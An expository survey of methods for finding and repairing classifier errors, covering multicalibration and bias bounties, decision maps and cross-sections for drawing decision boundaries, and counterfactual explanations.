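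For halfspaces in general, Hsu and colleagues proved that efficient auditing is impossible even with Gaussian data, if a problem from cryptography called "learning with errors" is as hard as researchers believe. The proof constructs outcomes that depend on a secret direction s. The outcome for input x is "yes" when

$$(s \cdot x + z) \bmod T \leq \frac{T}{2},$$

where z is a little random noise and T is a small width. If "yes" stands for an error, the errors form thin parallel stripes. Someone who knew s could describe them in one line. Without s, no efficient program can reliably tell them from coin tosses, or even detect that some halfspace has more errors than average. So an error region can have a compact description that nobody can find.

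This proof does not show that trained networks have such errors. It also does not settle the case of conjunctions, which Hsu and colleagues consider more natural for auditing and perhaps easier on well-behaved data.

### Repairing the errors that someone can describe

If a program can find a slice full of errors, a developer can try to repair them, and then search again. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, automated this cycle for classifiers with two classes, 0 and 1. The classifier outputs a probability f(x) that the true class y is 1. A simple learning program, the auditor, tries to predict the difference f(x) − y from the input. If it succeeds, the probabilities are systematically too high or too low for some recognisable inputs. The method then adjusts them and runs the auditor again. It stops when

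$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,(f(x) - y)\big] \leq \alpha$$

for every pattern c that the auditor can learn. Here α is a chosen tolerance. The number of rounds is at most proportional to 1/α², because each adjustment must reduce the classifier's average loss by a minimum amount.

Kim and colleagues tried this on a network that labels faces as male or female. It had an accuracy of 98.4% on test photographs from the collection used to train it, but it did much worse on two other collections. The auditor received a compressed version of each image instead of raw pixels, and no information about race. The repairs took seven rounds on the first collection and five on the second:

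| Collection and group | Error rate before repair | Error rate after repair |
|---|---|---|
| First collection, everyone | 5.4% | 4.1% |
| First collection, women | 23.1% | 11.3% |
| First collection, men | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| Second collection, everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| Second collection, darker-skinned people | 18.8% | 7.3% |
| Second collection, lighter-skinned people | 2.2% | 0.9% |

The repairs removed many errors, but the remaining ones still had a short description. Both before and after the repairs, the network erred about eight times as often on darker-skinned faces as on lighter-skinned ones. The second test set has only 415 people, so the later ratio comes from about 14 errors in one group and 2 in the other.

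The error rate for men also rose. Kim and colleagues proved a "do-no-harm" guarantee, but it only limits a group's new error rate to three times the old one plus an allowance that depends on α, so it permits a considerable increase.

Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, propose paying outsiders to find a model's weaknesses, as software companies do for security flaws. A participant submits a slice g of the inputs and a model h that does better on g than the developer's current model. If h passes a check on data the participants have not seen, the developer uses h for inputs in g and keeps the old model everywhere else. If g contains a fraction μ of the inputs and h lowers the error rate on g by Δ, the overall error rate falls by μΔ.

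This limits the number of repairs. If a classifier errs on 10% of inputs and every repair removes at least 0.1 percentage points of total error, there can be at most 100 repairs. A later repair might undo an earlier one where their slices overlap, so the method checks the earlier slices and restores an older version of the model if that version did better on them. In the end, the classifier is either close to the best possible or has no remaining weakness that any participant can both describe and improve.

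The amount of data needed for checking grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, but with the cube of the precision. Checking a million submissions for improvements of one percentage point in total error, with 95% confidence, requires about 1.1 billion examples under the formula in Globus-Harris and colleagues. This is a worst-case figure, and they mention a refinement that would reduce it about tenfold.

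They also held a trial with 83 students, in 36 teams, on classifiers of US census records. One of the most successful teams made 15 repairs. The first two, for men and for women, together replaced the model for everyone and cut the error rate from 28.0% to 17.0%. The other 13 reduced it only to 16.7%. Yet several of the team's own slices show that some of the remaining errors still had a short description. For example, the repair for real estate brokers and sales agents lowered their error rate only from 31.5% to 29.1%, so their occupation still identified a group with an error rate far above the average.

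Many teams found slices by scanning the table's columns for values on which the model made many errors. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that this would not be enough for images given only as pixels.

### Whether ordinary training makes the repairs

A developer may not need a separate repair step if training already removes the errors that a simple auditor could find. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proved such a result for two classes. *Multicalibration* is a stricter version of the condition above, in which the patterns c may also depend on the classifier's output. It requires the stated probabilities to match the actual frequencies within every sufficiently large group that the auditor can recognise.

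The proof uses the same repair step. Suppose an auditor network with k nodes finds a violation larger than γ. Joining the auditor to the classifier gives a network with about k more nodes and a squared error lower by more than γ². The average squared error lies between 0 and 1, so adding nodes can reduce it by this much at only about (k + 2)/γ² network sizes. At every other size, a network that minimises the squared error has no such violation.

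With k = 1,000 and γ = 0.1, there can be about 100,000 exceptional sizes. But the tolerance γ again applies to a group's size multiplied by its miscalibration. If a group makes up 1% of the data and its probabilities are off by 10 percentage points, that product is only 0.001. Ruling out such a group requires γ = 0.001, and the exceptions could then include every network with fewer than a billion nodes. The theorem therefore guarantees little for small groups. It also assumes that training finds nearly the lowest possible error on the true distribution, and Błasiok and colleagues warn that it does not cover actual training algorithms or limited data.

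*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports experiments in which some ordinary models already had low multicalibration error, but a further repair step was necessary in general.

### Errors that a description cannot repair

A true description of a classifier's errors is often not enough to correct them. Suppose a two-class classifier errs on 30% of blurry images. Changing its answer on every blurry image would make 70% of those answers wrong. Correcting the errors requires some way to tell which 30% are wrong, and knowing that an image is blurry isn't enough. Globus-Harris and colleagues require participants to submit a better model for this reason, and they use blurry images as their example of a group on which improvement may be impossible. The description is still useful to a person deciding when to double-check the classifier.

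Even a slice that consists entirely of errors can be hard to repair when there are many classes. Knowing that an answer is wrong identifies the right one if there are only two classes, but leaves K − 1 candidates if there are K. On ImageNet, a random choice among the remaining 999 classes would be right about once in a thousand tries.

Changing one class to another throughout a slice helps only if the new class is correct more often than the old one. Suppose a classifier answers "goblet" for every image in a slice and is right 40% of the time, while the other images are spread evenly over 20 classes. Each of those classes is correct for only 3% of the images, so "goblet" is still the best single answer despite being wrong 60% of the time. With K classes, the best single answer can be wrong for up to a share 1 − 1/K of the images, which is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand.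 With more classes, a describable slice can therefore have a higher error rate and still not be improved by replacing one class with another.

A repair can also change a classifier's confidence without changing its answers. If the classifier assigns 90% probability to its answers on blurry images but is right only 70% of the time, the methods above would lower the probability to about 70%. The errors stay the same, so "blurry" describes them just as well as before.

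Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, worked out what does change. They asked when an outside program can predict a classifier's loss on each input better than the classifier's own probability does. For two classes and squared error, the loss splits into two parts:

$$(y - p)^2 = p(1-p) + (y-p)(1-2p).$$

Here p is the stated probability of class 1. The first part, p(1 − p), is the expected loss if p is accurate. To improve on this estimate, the program must predict y − p from the input, which is possible only if the probabilities are systematically wrong for some recognisable group. Such errors violate multicalibration, and a developer could use them to correct the probabilities. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) restates this connection for the number of errors made by classifiers that may decline to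 answer.

In experiments with several kinds of model, Gollakota and colleagues found that outside programs had a larger advantage when multicalibration was worse. The claim that describable errors get repaired should therefore be limited to errors whose descriptions predict them better than the classifier's own confidence does. Descriptions that merely agree with the confidence remain after repair, and someone who never sees the confidence can still learn a good deal from them.

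Even the narrower claim fails when the user has information that the developer lacked. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a network to screen X-rays and also has doctors' observations and patients' medical histories, while the developer had only the images. The network may have no weakness that anyone could describe from the X-rays alone, but still err often for patients with a particular history. The hospital could find this pattern and use it to improve the predictions.

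## Drawing boundaries in two dimensions

A developer who cannot describe a region of errors in words may recognise it in a picture. If a classifier takes only two input numbers, the developer can draw this picture by running the classifier at every point of a grid and colouring each point by the class it returns. A grid with 50 steps per axis has 2,500 points. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 input numbers, so the same kind of grid would have 50³⁰⁷² points, a number with more than 5,000 digits. Any picture of an image classifier therefore leaves out nearly all possible inputs, and the main choice is which ones to include.

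### How to make a decision map

A *decision map* is built around a collection of real inputs. A program makes one in four steps:

1. It gives each input, such as one of 5,000 images, a position in the plane, with similar inputs close together. This step is the *projection*, and t-SNE and UMAP are two popular methods for it.
2. It fits an *inverse projection*, a function that turns any position in the plane back into a full input. The position of each original input should give back something close to that input.
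3. It lays a grid of pixels over the plane and uses the inverse projection to generate an input for each pixel.
4. It runs the classifier on every generated input and colours the pixel by the resulting class.

If f is the classifier and P⁻¹ the inverse projection, pixel p gets the colour of class f(P⁻¹(p)). P⁻¹ is not a true inverse, because a projection can put two different inputs in the same place and P⁻¹ can return only one of them. Flattening a sphere, for example, puts a point on its front and a point on its back together. Most pixels also lie between the projected original inputs, so there is no original to compare the generated input with.

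DBM ("decision boundary map") projects the data to two dimensions with UMAP or t-SNE, then trains a separate neural network to map two-dimensional points back to the original space. SDBM trains one network for both directions, which makes smoother maps but doesn't let the user choose the projection. Both methods use the classifier only in the colouring step.

DeepView, which Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019) introduced in *DeepView*, uses the classifier from the start, to decide which inputs are similar. It divides the straight line between inputs x and y into n steps, with points $q_0, \dots, q_n$, and adds up two kinds of change along the way:

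$$d(x, y) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-\lambda)\, d_{JS}\big(f(q_{i-1}), f(q_i)\big) + \lambda\, \|q_{i-1} - q_i\|.$$

Here f gives the class probabilities, $d_{JS}$ is a standard measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ, and λ, set to 0.65, is the weight on ordinary distance. Two images of ships therefore count as farther apart when a region of "car" lies between them. A version of UMAP projects the inputs using these distances. To generate an input for a pixel, DeepView averages stored images, one per data point, giving the most weight to those nearest the pixel.

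Schulz and colleagues tested DeepView on 300 CIFAR-10 images. The colour at an image's position on the map matched the network's prediction for 99.5% of the images used to fit the map, but for only 83.3% of held-out images.

### Every map is a surface

Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, investigated where the generated inputs lie. They began with three measurements of 100 iris flowers from two species, data they could draw in full. They trained six kinds of classifier, ran each one at every point of a 150 × 150 × 150 grid to find its true regions, and added the inputs generated by DBM, SDBM and DeepView to the drawing.

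For all three methods, the generated inputs formed a surface that passed among the flowers and crossed the true boundary at roughly right angles. The lines on a decision map show where this surface meets the boundary. DBM and SDBM produced smooth surfaces that lay some distance from many of the flowers, so their maps show more of how a classifier extrapolates. DeepView produced a rougher surface that connected the flowers, so its map mostly shows how the classifier behaves near and between them.

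One of the classifiers, a decision tree, gave a species two separate regions, and only the DBM map showed both. *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (Wang and Telea, 2025) later compared six methods and found that none of the maps, including DBM's, showed both regions. This comparison ran DBM with a different projection, so its earlier success was probably partly luck.

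With more than three dimensions nobody can draw the surface, so Wang and Telea measured its *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent directions in which points spread out locally. For each point, they took its 120 nearest neighbours and counted how many directions were necessary to account for 95% of their variance. Points on a flat sheet need two. They compared real inputs with the versions that come back after projection and inverse projection:

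| Data | Numbers per input | Real inputs | After DBM | After SDBM | After DeepView |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial clusters | 10 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Artificial clusters | 30 | 26.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Artificial clusters | 100 | 66.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Smartphone motion data | 561 | 54.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 53.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

The exact estimates of dimension depend on the method used, but the gap between real inputs and those generated from pixels is large in every row. For DBM and SDBM, the generated inputs had an estimated dimension of exactly 2 almost everywhere. For DeepView, the estimate averaged 2.2 and reached 9 near some data points, but it fell close to 2 when Wang and Telea zoomed in on such areas with a finer grid. DeepView's inputs therefore also lie on a surface, though a more crumpled one.

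This result may seem obvious, since the inverse projection receives only two numbers. Wang and Telea reply, correctly, that some curves and surfaces are so convoluted that they fill a space of higher dimension, and that nobody had measured how close existing methods come to doing this. But any method whose output changes smoothly from pixel to pixel could not have filled the space. Their findings on how the surface affects the picture are more useful.

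A logistic regression classifier with two classes has a flat boundary. In the later comparison, DeepView and iLAMP drew it as jagged, with disconnected regions, because their surfaces were crumpled. Even the methods with smoother surfaces mostly drew it as a curve. iMDS kept it straight, but the images it generated for handwritten digits were basically noise. Wang and Telea recommend the smoother methods and warn that a crumpled surface can make a simple classifier look complicated.

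The choice of method also affects comparisons between classifiers. DBM and SDBM use the same surface for every classifier if the data stay the same, so a difference between two maps comes from the classifiers. DeepView's surface changes with the classifier, so two of its maps may differ for that reason alone.

### Adding distances and moving the surface

The boundary can also run alongside the surface, just off it, where no line appears on the map. Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2024), in *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps*, add a view that reveals this. For each pixel, a program searches for the smallest change Δ to the generated input that alters its class:

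$$\min_{\Delta}\; \|\Delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(P^{-1}(p) + \Delta) \neq f(P^{-1}(p)).$$

In their main example, a network that reads handwritten digits, the plain map made the network look confident everywhere except along the lines. The distance view showed that some whole regions of the map were close to a boundary in the data space. This is to be expected from the measurements of Paiton and colleagues, who found a boundary near CIFAR-10 images in dozens of directions.

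Other views show how far each generated input is from the nearest training example, and how much the inverse projection stretches the plane. Where the stretching is strong, neighbouring pixels represent very different inputs, and the position of a line on the map means little. Machado and colleagues also tried to predict where the classifier would be easy to corrupt. They took 10 wrongly labelled inputs from an area where its logits changed quickly, added them to 5,000 correctly labelled ones, and retrained it. The map changed visibly. It barely changed when they used 100 wrongly labelled inputs from an area where the logits changed slowly.

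These views describe the neighbourhood of the surface, whereas *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets the user move the surface itself. The method summarises what the projection discards about each input in 16 further numbers, z, and a network called the decoder generates an input from the position and z together. During training, another network predicts the position from z, and the method incurs a penalty when the prediction is accurate, so z contains mostly information that the position lacks. For handwritten digits, the position determined which digit appeared, and z determined its style, such as its slant.

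The user picks a place s on the map and a target input t, then moves a slider, α. The input for pixel p becomes

$$\text{Dec}\Big(p,\; z_p + \alpha\, e^{-\|p - s\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}\,(z_t - z_s)\Big),$$

where Dec is the decoder and σ sets how far the pull extends across the map. At α = 0 the surface is fixed, as in other methods. As the user increases α, the part of the surface around s moves towards the target, and the colours change to show the classes it now passes through.

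Wang and colleagues pooled the inputs from 50 slider positions and measured an intrinsic dimension of about 3, compared with about 2 for the fixed surface. The user still sees one surface at a time, but moving the slider sweeps it through a third dimension. Published estimates of the intrinsic dimension of handwritten digits range from 13 to 33, so a single target leaves most directions unexplored.

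### Projecting feature contributions

A map may also be wrong about the data used to make it. *Map accuracy* is the share of real inputs that fall on the colour of the class the classifier gives them. In *ShapDBM*, Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026) found that DBM's map accuracy was only 25.3% for a classifier of photographed house numbers, although the classifier was right 95.3% of the time. The map consisted of small fragments. Watkin and colleagues suspect the projection had grouped the photographs by colour, which matters little for reading digits.

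They solve this by projecting *Shapley values* instead of the inputs. The Shapley value of a feature is its contribution to the classifier's output, found by comparing outputs with and without the feature across many subsets of the other features. Two photographs of a 3 may differ in most pixels but have similar Shapley values, in which case they should land close together in the projection. The inverse projection still generates ordinary inputs, so the classifier can run on them.

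| Data | Classifier's accuracy | Map accuracy, projecting inputs | Map accuracy, projecting Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| House numbers | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| Four classes from CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

Accuracy rose substantially for house numbers but fell on the other two data sets. With four classes, random colours would be right about a quarter of the time, so neither CIFAR map reliably shows how the network behaves. Early attempts with all ten CIFAR-10 classes stayed below 20% accuracy. The method is also slow, taking about 21 hours for the house numbers.

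The house-number map showed that the digits 3 and 7 each had separate areas for bright digits on a dark background and dark digits on a bright one. Watkin and colleagues then trained a new network with a filter that reduced images of these two digits to their edges, and accuracy rose by 1.3%. Earlier researchers had gained 0.65% by filtering every class. The 1.3% gain is meaningful only if the test images were not filtered the same way, because filtering only 3s and 7s would reveal which images belonged to those two classes.

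The images generated for the CIFAR classes did not resemble the originals at all. Watkin and colleagues don't see this as a problem, because the map is meant to show the classifier's behaviour, not the data. That is reasonable for someone studying the classifier as a mathematical function, but less reassuring for a developer who wants to know which photographs the network will misclassify, since the network won't be used on such blurry images.

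### Flat cross-sections

A *cross-section* avoids the inverse projection altogether. Choose three inputs that do not lie on one line, and classify every point

$$u = x_1 + a\,(x_2 - x_1) + b\,(x_3 - x_1)$$

for a range of values of a and b. These points form a flat plane through the three inputs. Drawn to scale, the picture keeps true distances, and a flat boundary always appears as a straight line.

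A cross-section shows only one plane out of a vast number. By the square-root rule of Fawzi and colleagues, the nearest boundary within two random directions out of 3,072 is typically about 39 times as far away as the nearest boundary overall. An image can therefore look far from any boundary on a random cross-section even when a tiny change in another direction would alter its class. A plane through three photographs also contains mostly blends of them, like double exposures.

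Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, used planes through three images to compare training runs. They had a reason not to use random images. Suppose a network's output f lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most L/√n per unit of distance, where n is the number of pixel values. For an image of uniformly random pixels, Somepalli and colleagues proved that the output lies within t of its median with probability at least

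$$1 - \frac{L}{\pi t \sqrt{n}}\, e^{-2\pi n t^2 / L^2}.$$

With n = 3,072, L = 5 and t = 0.1, this is 99.99%. A picture made from such images would be a single colour. But the condition is strict. The ordinary networks that Paiton and colleagues measured switched class within a distance of 0.25 for nearly every image, so the formula guarantees little about them.

In the comparison, changing the network's design visibly changed its boundaries, but repeated training runs of the same design produced very similar pictures, especially for wide networks. Very narrow and very wide networks had relatively few regions and reproduced them well from run to run, while networks of intermediate width had the least reproducible boundaries. Cross-sections are useful for comparing networks because the plane depends only on the three images, so any difference between two pictures must come from the networks.

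### Exact lines

A picture made from a grid can miss a region narrower than the gap between grid points. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes the boundary on a flat cross-section exactly, up to rounding error. It works for networks built from piecewise-linear operations, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into pieces, and within each piece $\omega$ its output for an input $u$ is a linear function, $A_\omega u + b_\omega$.

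The program starts with a polygon in the chosen plane. Each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line, and these lines cut the polygon into pieces. Within each piece, the units of the second layer also switch along straight lines, which cut it further, and so on through the network. In every final piece, the points where two classes tie lie on a straight line, and these segments together form the boundary. The program took 134 seconds on a one-layer network with 8 million parameters and found 132,000 pieces. It took about seven minutes to find 1,000 pieces for VGG16, a deeper network with 138 million parameters.

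Because the line is exact, the program can also produce inputs that lie on it. Humayun and colleagues did this for a network that classifies handwritten digits and had mistaken a 3 for a 2. Some of the images on the boundary between the two classes were clearly 3s to a human eye, so the boundary was probably in the wrong place. In a second network, the images on the boundary between "top" and "trouser" looked like a mixture of both. Judging these images requires knowledge of digits and clothes that the viewer already has, as expected from Chen and colleagues' theorem about explanations.

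### Language models on a plane

Drawing a decision boundary does not require a cross-section of the data if the task has only two input numbers. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave language models labelled examples of such a task and had them classify each point on a 50-by-50 grid, one point per prompt.

With 128 examples in the prompt, all six models in the main comparison, from a Llama model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-4o, produced fragmented regions, even when a straight line separated the two classes. More examples generally made the models more accurate, but when Zhao and colleagues increased the number from 8 to 256 for one Llama model, its regions stayed fragmented. A model can have high test accuracy despite fragmented regions, because a test on 100 points, the number they used, has a 37%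 chance of missing every error in specks that cover 1% of the inputs.

The pictures also changed when Zhao and colleagues shuffled the examples or swapped the names of the two classes. Each picture is therefore valid for only one prompt, and because the prompt is part of the input, the picture is in that sense a cross-section. Training a Llama model on 1,000 similar tasks made its boundaries smoother when it adjusted the attention layers or the layer that converts text into numbers, but not when it adjusted only the final layer. Part of the problem may be that these models read a coordinate as a string of characters. The models tested all date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

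### What a viewer can conclude

A plane through a doughnut can show two separate discs, although the doughnut is in one piece. The same can happen to decision regions on any picture that leaves out dimensions. Some other conclusions depend on the kind of picture:

| What the viewer sees | On a decision map | On a flat cross-section |
|---|---|---|
| One unbroken area of a colour | These inputs lie in one connected piece of the region, if the surface has no jumps | These inputs lie in one connected piece of the region |
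| Two separate areas of a colour | They may join outside the surface | They may join outside the plane |
| A jagged line | The boundary or the surface may be jagged | The boundary is jagged |
| A point far from any line | The boundary may still be close | The boundary is far away in this plane but may be close in other directions |

The first row assumes a grid fine enough to catch thin gaps, which SplineCam guarantees.

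The colours in these pictures show only the classifier's answers. To find errors, a developer can add real inputs, coloured by their true classes, and look for points whose colour differs from the background. On a decision map, a mismatch may also come from an error in the map. If map accuracy is 85% and the classifier's accuracy is 95%, false mismatches could easily outnumber real errors, so the developer has to check the classifier's answer for each point.

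The decision maps described above have at most ten classes. With a thousand, viewers could not match colours to names. A developer could give all dogs one colour, but this would hide the borders between breeds, where many of the errors are. Drawing each class against all the others would take a thousand maps. A program can display the class name under the cursor, but the viewer then has to explore the map piece by piece.

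A two-dimensional picture limits how many pairs of classes can share a border, whatever colours are used. If each class occupies one connected area, at most 24 of the 45 pairs can be neighbours with ten classes, and at most 0.6% of the pairs with a thousand. Splitting classes into several areas allows more borders but makes the picture harder to read. With a thousand classes, a map of 500 by 500 pixels also has only 250 pixels per class on average.

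There is little evidence on whether viewers draw correct conclusions from such pictures. The LCIP paper includes a study with 15 participants, who matched generated animal pictures to real ones, tried to tell the two apart, put morphing sequences in order and edited pictures with the slider. They could not reliably distinguish generated pictures from real ones, which is a good result for the inverse projection, but they answered no questions about a classifier. Wang (2025) reports in *Enhanced Decision Maps for Exploring Classification Models* that decision maps helped geologists interpret a classifier of mineral deposits, but this was a case study, which is weaker evidence than a test with known answers.

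Schulz and colleagues came close to such a test. They added a small pattern to some pictures of clothing and changed their labels, then trained a network on the pictures so that it called bags with this pattern "trousers". The network was still 90% accurate on clean pictures, so the fault was not easy to detect from its accuracy. On the DeepView map, some of the trousers lay suspiciously close to the bags, and the images generated there showed bags with the pattern in one corner. But the researchers had planted the fault themselves, so they knew there was something to find. A fairer test would give the map to people who did not know about the fault, along with maps of networks without one.

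## Explaining boundaries with counterfactual examples and rules

A decision map covers thousands of inputs at once, but a developer or user often wants to know what would have changed the classifier's answer for a single input. A *counterfactual* is a changed version of the input that the classifier puts in a different class, ideally the nearest such version. In the three-class example, the model puts (0.4, 0.1) in class C. The nearest point on the boundary of C is (0.44, 0.12), and the model puts inputs just beyond it in class A.

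### The nearest input in another class

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactuals as explanations for people affected by automated decisions. A bank might tell an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. The applicant doesn't have to understand the model to learn what would have to change.

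To find a counterfactual u′ for an input u, a program minimises

$$\lambda\,(f(u') - y')^2 + d(u, u'),$$

where f is the model's output, y′ is the desired output and d measures distance. The program raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. The methods that train neural networks also work here, except that they now adjust the input and keep the network's weights fixed.

The choice of distance can change the explanation. In one test, a network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For a student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, Wachter and colleagues asked what would lower the prediction to the average for all students. With ordinary squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. After they scaled each feature by its spread, they got a different answer that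 was also true of the network, a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34.

In *Decision Boundary Visualization for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Sohns, Garth and Leitte (2023) treat a set of counterfactuals as a sample of the decision boundary. They note that finding the best counterfactual is NP-hard, so no known program can do it efficiently in every case. In practice, programs look for a good counterfactual instead of the best one, or search from several starting points and return several counterfactuals.

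### Changes too small to see

For images, searching for the nearest counterfactual is essentially the same as searching for an adversarial example. Paiton and colleagues found that most CIFAR-10 images lie so close to another class that the nearest counterfactual usually looks identical to the original. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the search produces images slightly outside the set of real ones, and they warn that counterfactuals are not yet reliable explanations for such data.

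Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the two differ in meaning, because a change explains something only if people can interpret it. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, adds that they also differ formally in their relation to the true class. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual may be classified correctly. For example, if a counterfactual changes a 9 into an image that everyone would read as a 7, the classifier is correct to label it "7".

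In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) used several methods to change an image of a handwritten 9 so that a network would classify it as a 7. The method of Wachter and colleagues returned an almost unchanged 9, another returned something that looked like an adversarial example, and a third, REVISE, returned a plausible 7. The network classified all three as 7s with high confidence.

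REVISE gets its plausible digit from a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic data. It searches the short codes from which this network builds images, so it considers only images the network can produce. Newer methods often use diffusion models, which turn noise into an image in many small steps. *FiRe* (2026) describes two such methods, DiME and ACE. DiME uses the classifier's gradients to steer these steps towards the target class. ACE starts from an adversarial change and uses the diffusion model to make it more meaningful.

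The classifier and the generator can pull in opposite directions. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, compress a photograph into a code, mix it with noise and let a generative model restore it in 20 steps. At each step, v is the generator's direction towards a realistic image and w is the direction that makes the target class more likely. If these conflict, the method splits w into a part along v and a part at right angles to it, and weakens only the former:

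$$\hat w = w_\perp + (1 - \beta)\, w_\parallel.$$

β rises from 0 to 1 as the conflict grows. When adding or removing smiles, the method changed the classifier's answer for 99.6% of faces and was 2.5 times as fast as the strongest competing method.

### Classifier or generator

The new class given to the finished image is a fact about the classifier, but many different images would receive that class, and the generator helps select the one the viewer sees. In CLEAR, setting β to 1 removes everything in the classifier's direction that opposes the generator. CLEAR also copies most of the original photograph unchanged and edits only an area that strongly influences the target class, so the explanation would not reveal whether the classifier also responds to changes elsewhere in the background.

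Wachter and colleagues noticed a similar asymmetry in the law school test. For Black students, the counterfactuals changed their race to white, which proves that the network used race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race is irrelevant. Likewise, a visible change in a generated image is good evidence that the classifier responds to the changed feature, at least in combination with the other changes, but the absence of a change is only weak evidence that the classifier ignores a feature.

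Altmeyer and colleagues avoid a separate generator by adding a term to the search that rewards a high logit for the target class. Their counterfactuals should be only as realistic as what the classifier has learned allows, so an odd-looking result may reveal a poor classifier. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) move an image's features straight across the flat boundary between two classes in the last layer, up to their reflection on the other side. They train a network to turn each point on the way into a picture, so a generator still produces the pictures, but the classifier's own boundary determines the path. Training this network to keep the pictures close to the original produced invisible changes again, so they instead trained it to keep relative distances in the pictures similar to those between features.

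*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) creates counterfactuals without a generative model. For a brain scan classified as healthy, the method retrieves the most similar scan classified as diseased, along with a minimal set of pixels sufficient for that classification. It then shifts the pixels in a small rectangle of the healthy scan towards the values of those pixels until the classification changes, and tries a larger rectangle if it doesn't. On 560 brain scans and 277 skin images, the results stayed closer to the originals than those of generative methods. The altered patch need not look like a tumour, and Kelly and colleagues argue that an audit should expose such discrepancies. They are right if the aim is to find faults rather than to illustrate a disease.

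*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) proposes another check, which is to test whether a change also flips the answer of a retrained model. If it does, this suggests that the change reflects more than a quirk of one network's weights. But people still may not be able to see what changed. In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, a new network learned useful information from tiny alterations made to fool another network. The check would also discard changes that depend on a quirk of one network's weights, even though such quirks can cause real errors.

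### Which other class

With K classes, each input has K − 1 nearest counterfactuals, one for each other class the classifier can predict. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so its 50,000 validation images have almost 50 million. Wachter and colleagues let the user choose the target class, while other methods accept whichever class is nearest. In experiments by Sohns and colleagues, usually only two classes met at any part of the boundary, so an input may have few natural target classes. However, their method is for classifiers with a limited number of input variables, so this finding may not apply to ImageNet.

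The class with the second-highest score, another obvious choice, is not always the nearest. In last-layer features, the distance to a tie depends on the difference in weights as well as in scores, so a lower-scoring class can be nearer if its weights differ more from the winner's.

Comparing only two classes can also be misleading. From (0.4, 0.1) in the three-class example, the nearest point where B and C tie is (0.48, 0.26), at a distance of 0.18, but A wins there with a score of 0.48. The nearest point of B's region is the corner at (1/3, 1/3), 0.24 away. A method that considers only the source and target classes therefore has to check that no third class wins at the point it finds.

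Tests of visual counterfactuals mostly avoid the problem of choosing a target class. Kelly and colleagues used two-class classifiers, and Zeng and colleagues tested three hand-picked pairs of ImageNet classes out of a possible 499,500, such as cougar and cheetah. For investigating a known error, it is better to use the true class as the target, since the counterfactual then shows what the classifier would have needed to get the image right.

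Even with a good contrast class, the viewer has to notice what changed and put it into words. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) lets users switch named concepts on and off. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) describes the changes in ordinary language, for a classifier that decides whether a picture is private. Named concepts are easier to remember and apply to new images, but they can't show that a classifier depends on something nobody has named.

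There is little evidence yet on what people learn from such images. Zeng and colleagues rely on automatic measures of realism, similarity and speed. *DEXTER* (2025) tested a related method that explains a classifier with generated images and written reports. The researchers trained classifiers with and without gender bias, and 100 crowd workers rated from 1 to 5 how well the reports reflected its presence or absence. A high rating would show that a report seems accurate, but not that readers could use it to predict the classifier's errors.

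### Fitting a straight boundary nearby

A counterfactual gives one point across the boundary. To learn which features matter there, a program can fit a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a linear surrogate around one input. It describes a text by which words are present, or an image by which patches are visible. It then removes random words or greys out random patches, runs the classifier on each altered version z, and chooses the linear model g that minimises

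$$\sum_z e^{-D(u,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2.$$

Here f is the probability of one class, D is the distance from the original input, and σ sets how quickly a version's influence fades with distance. A limit on the number of features keeps the explanation short.

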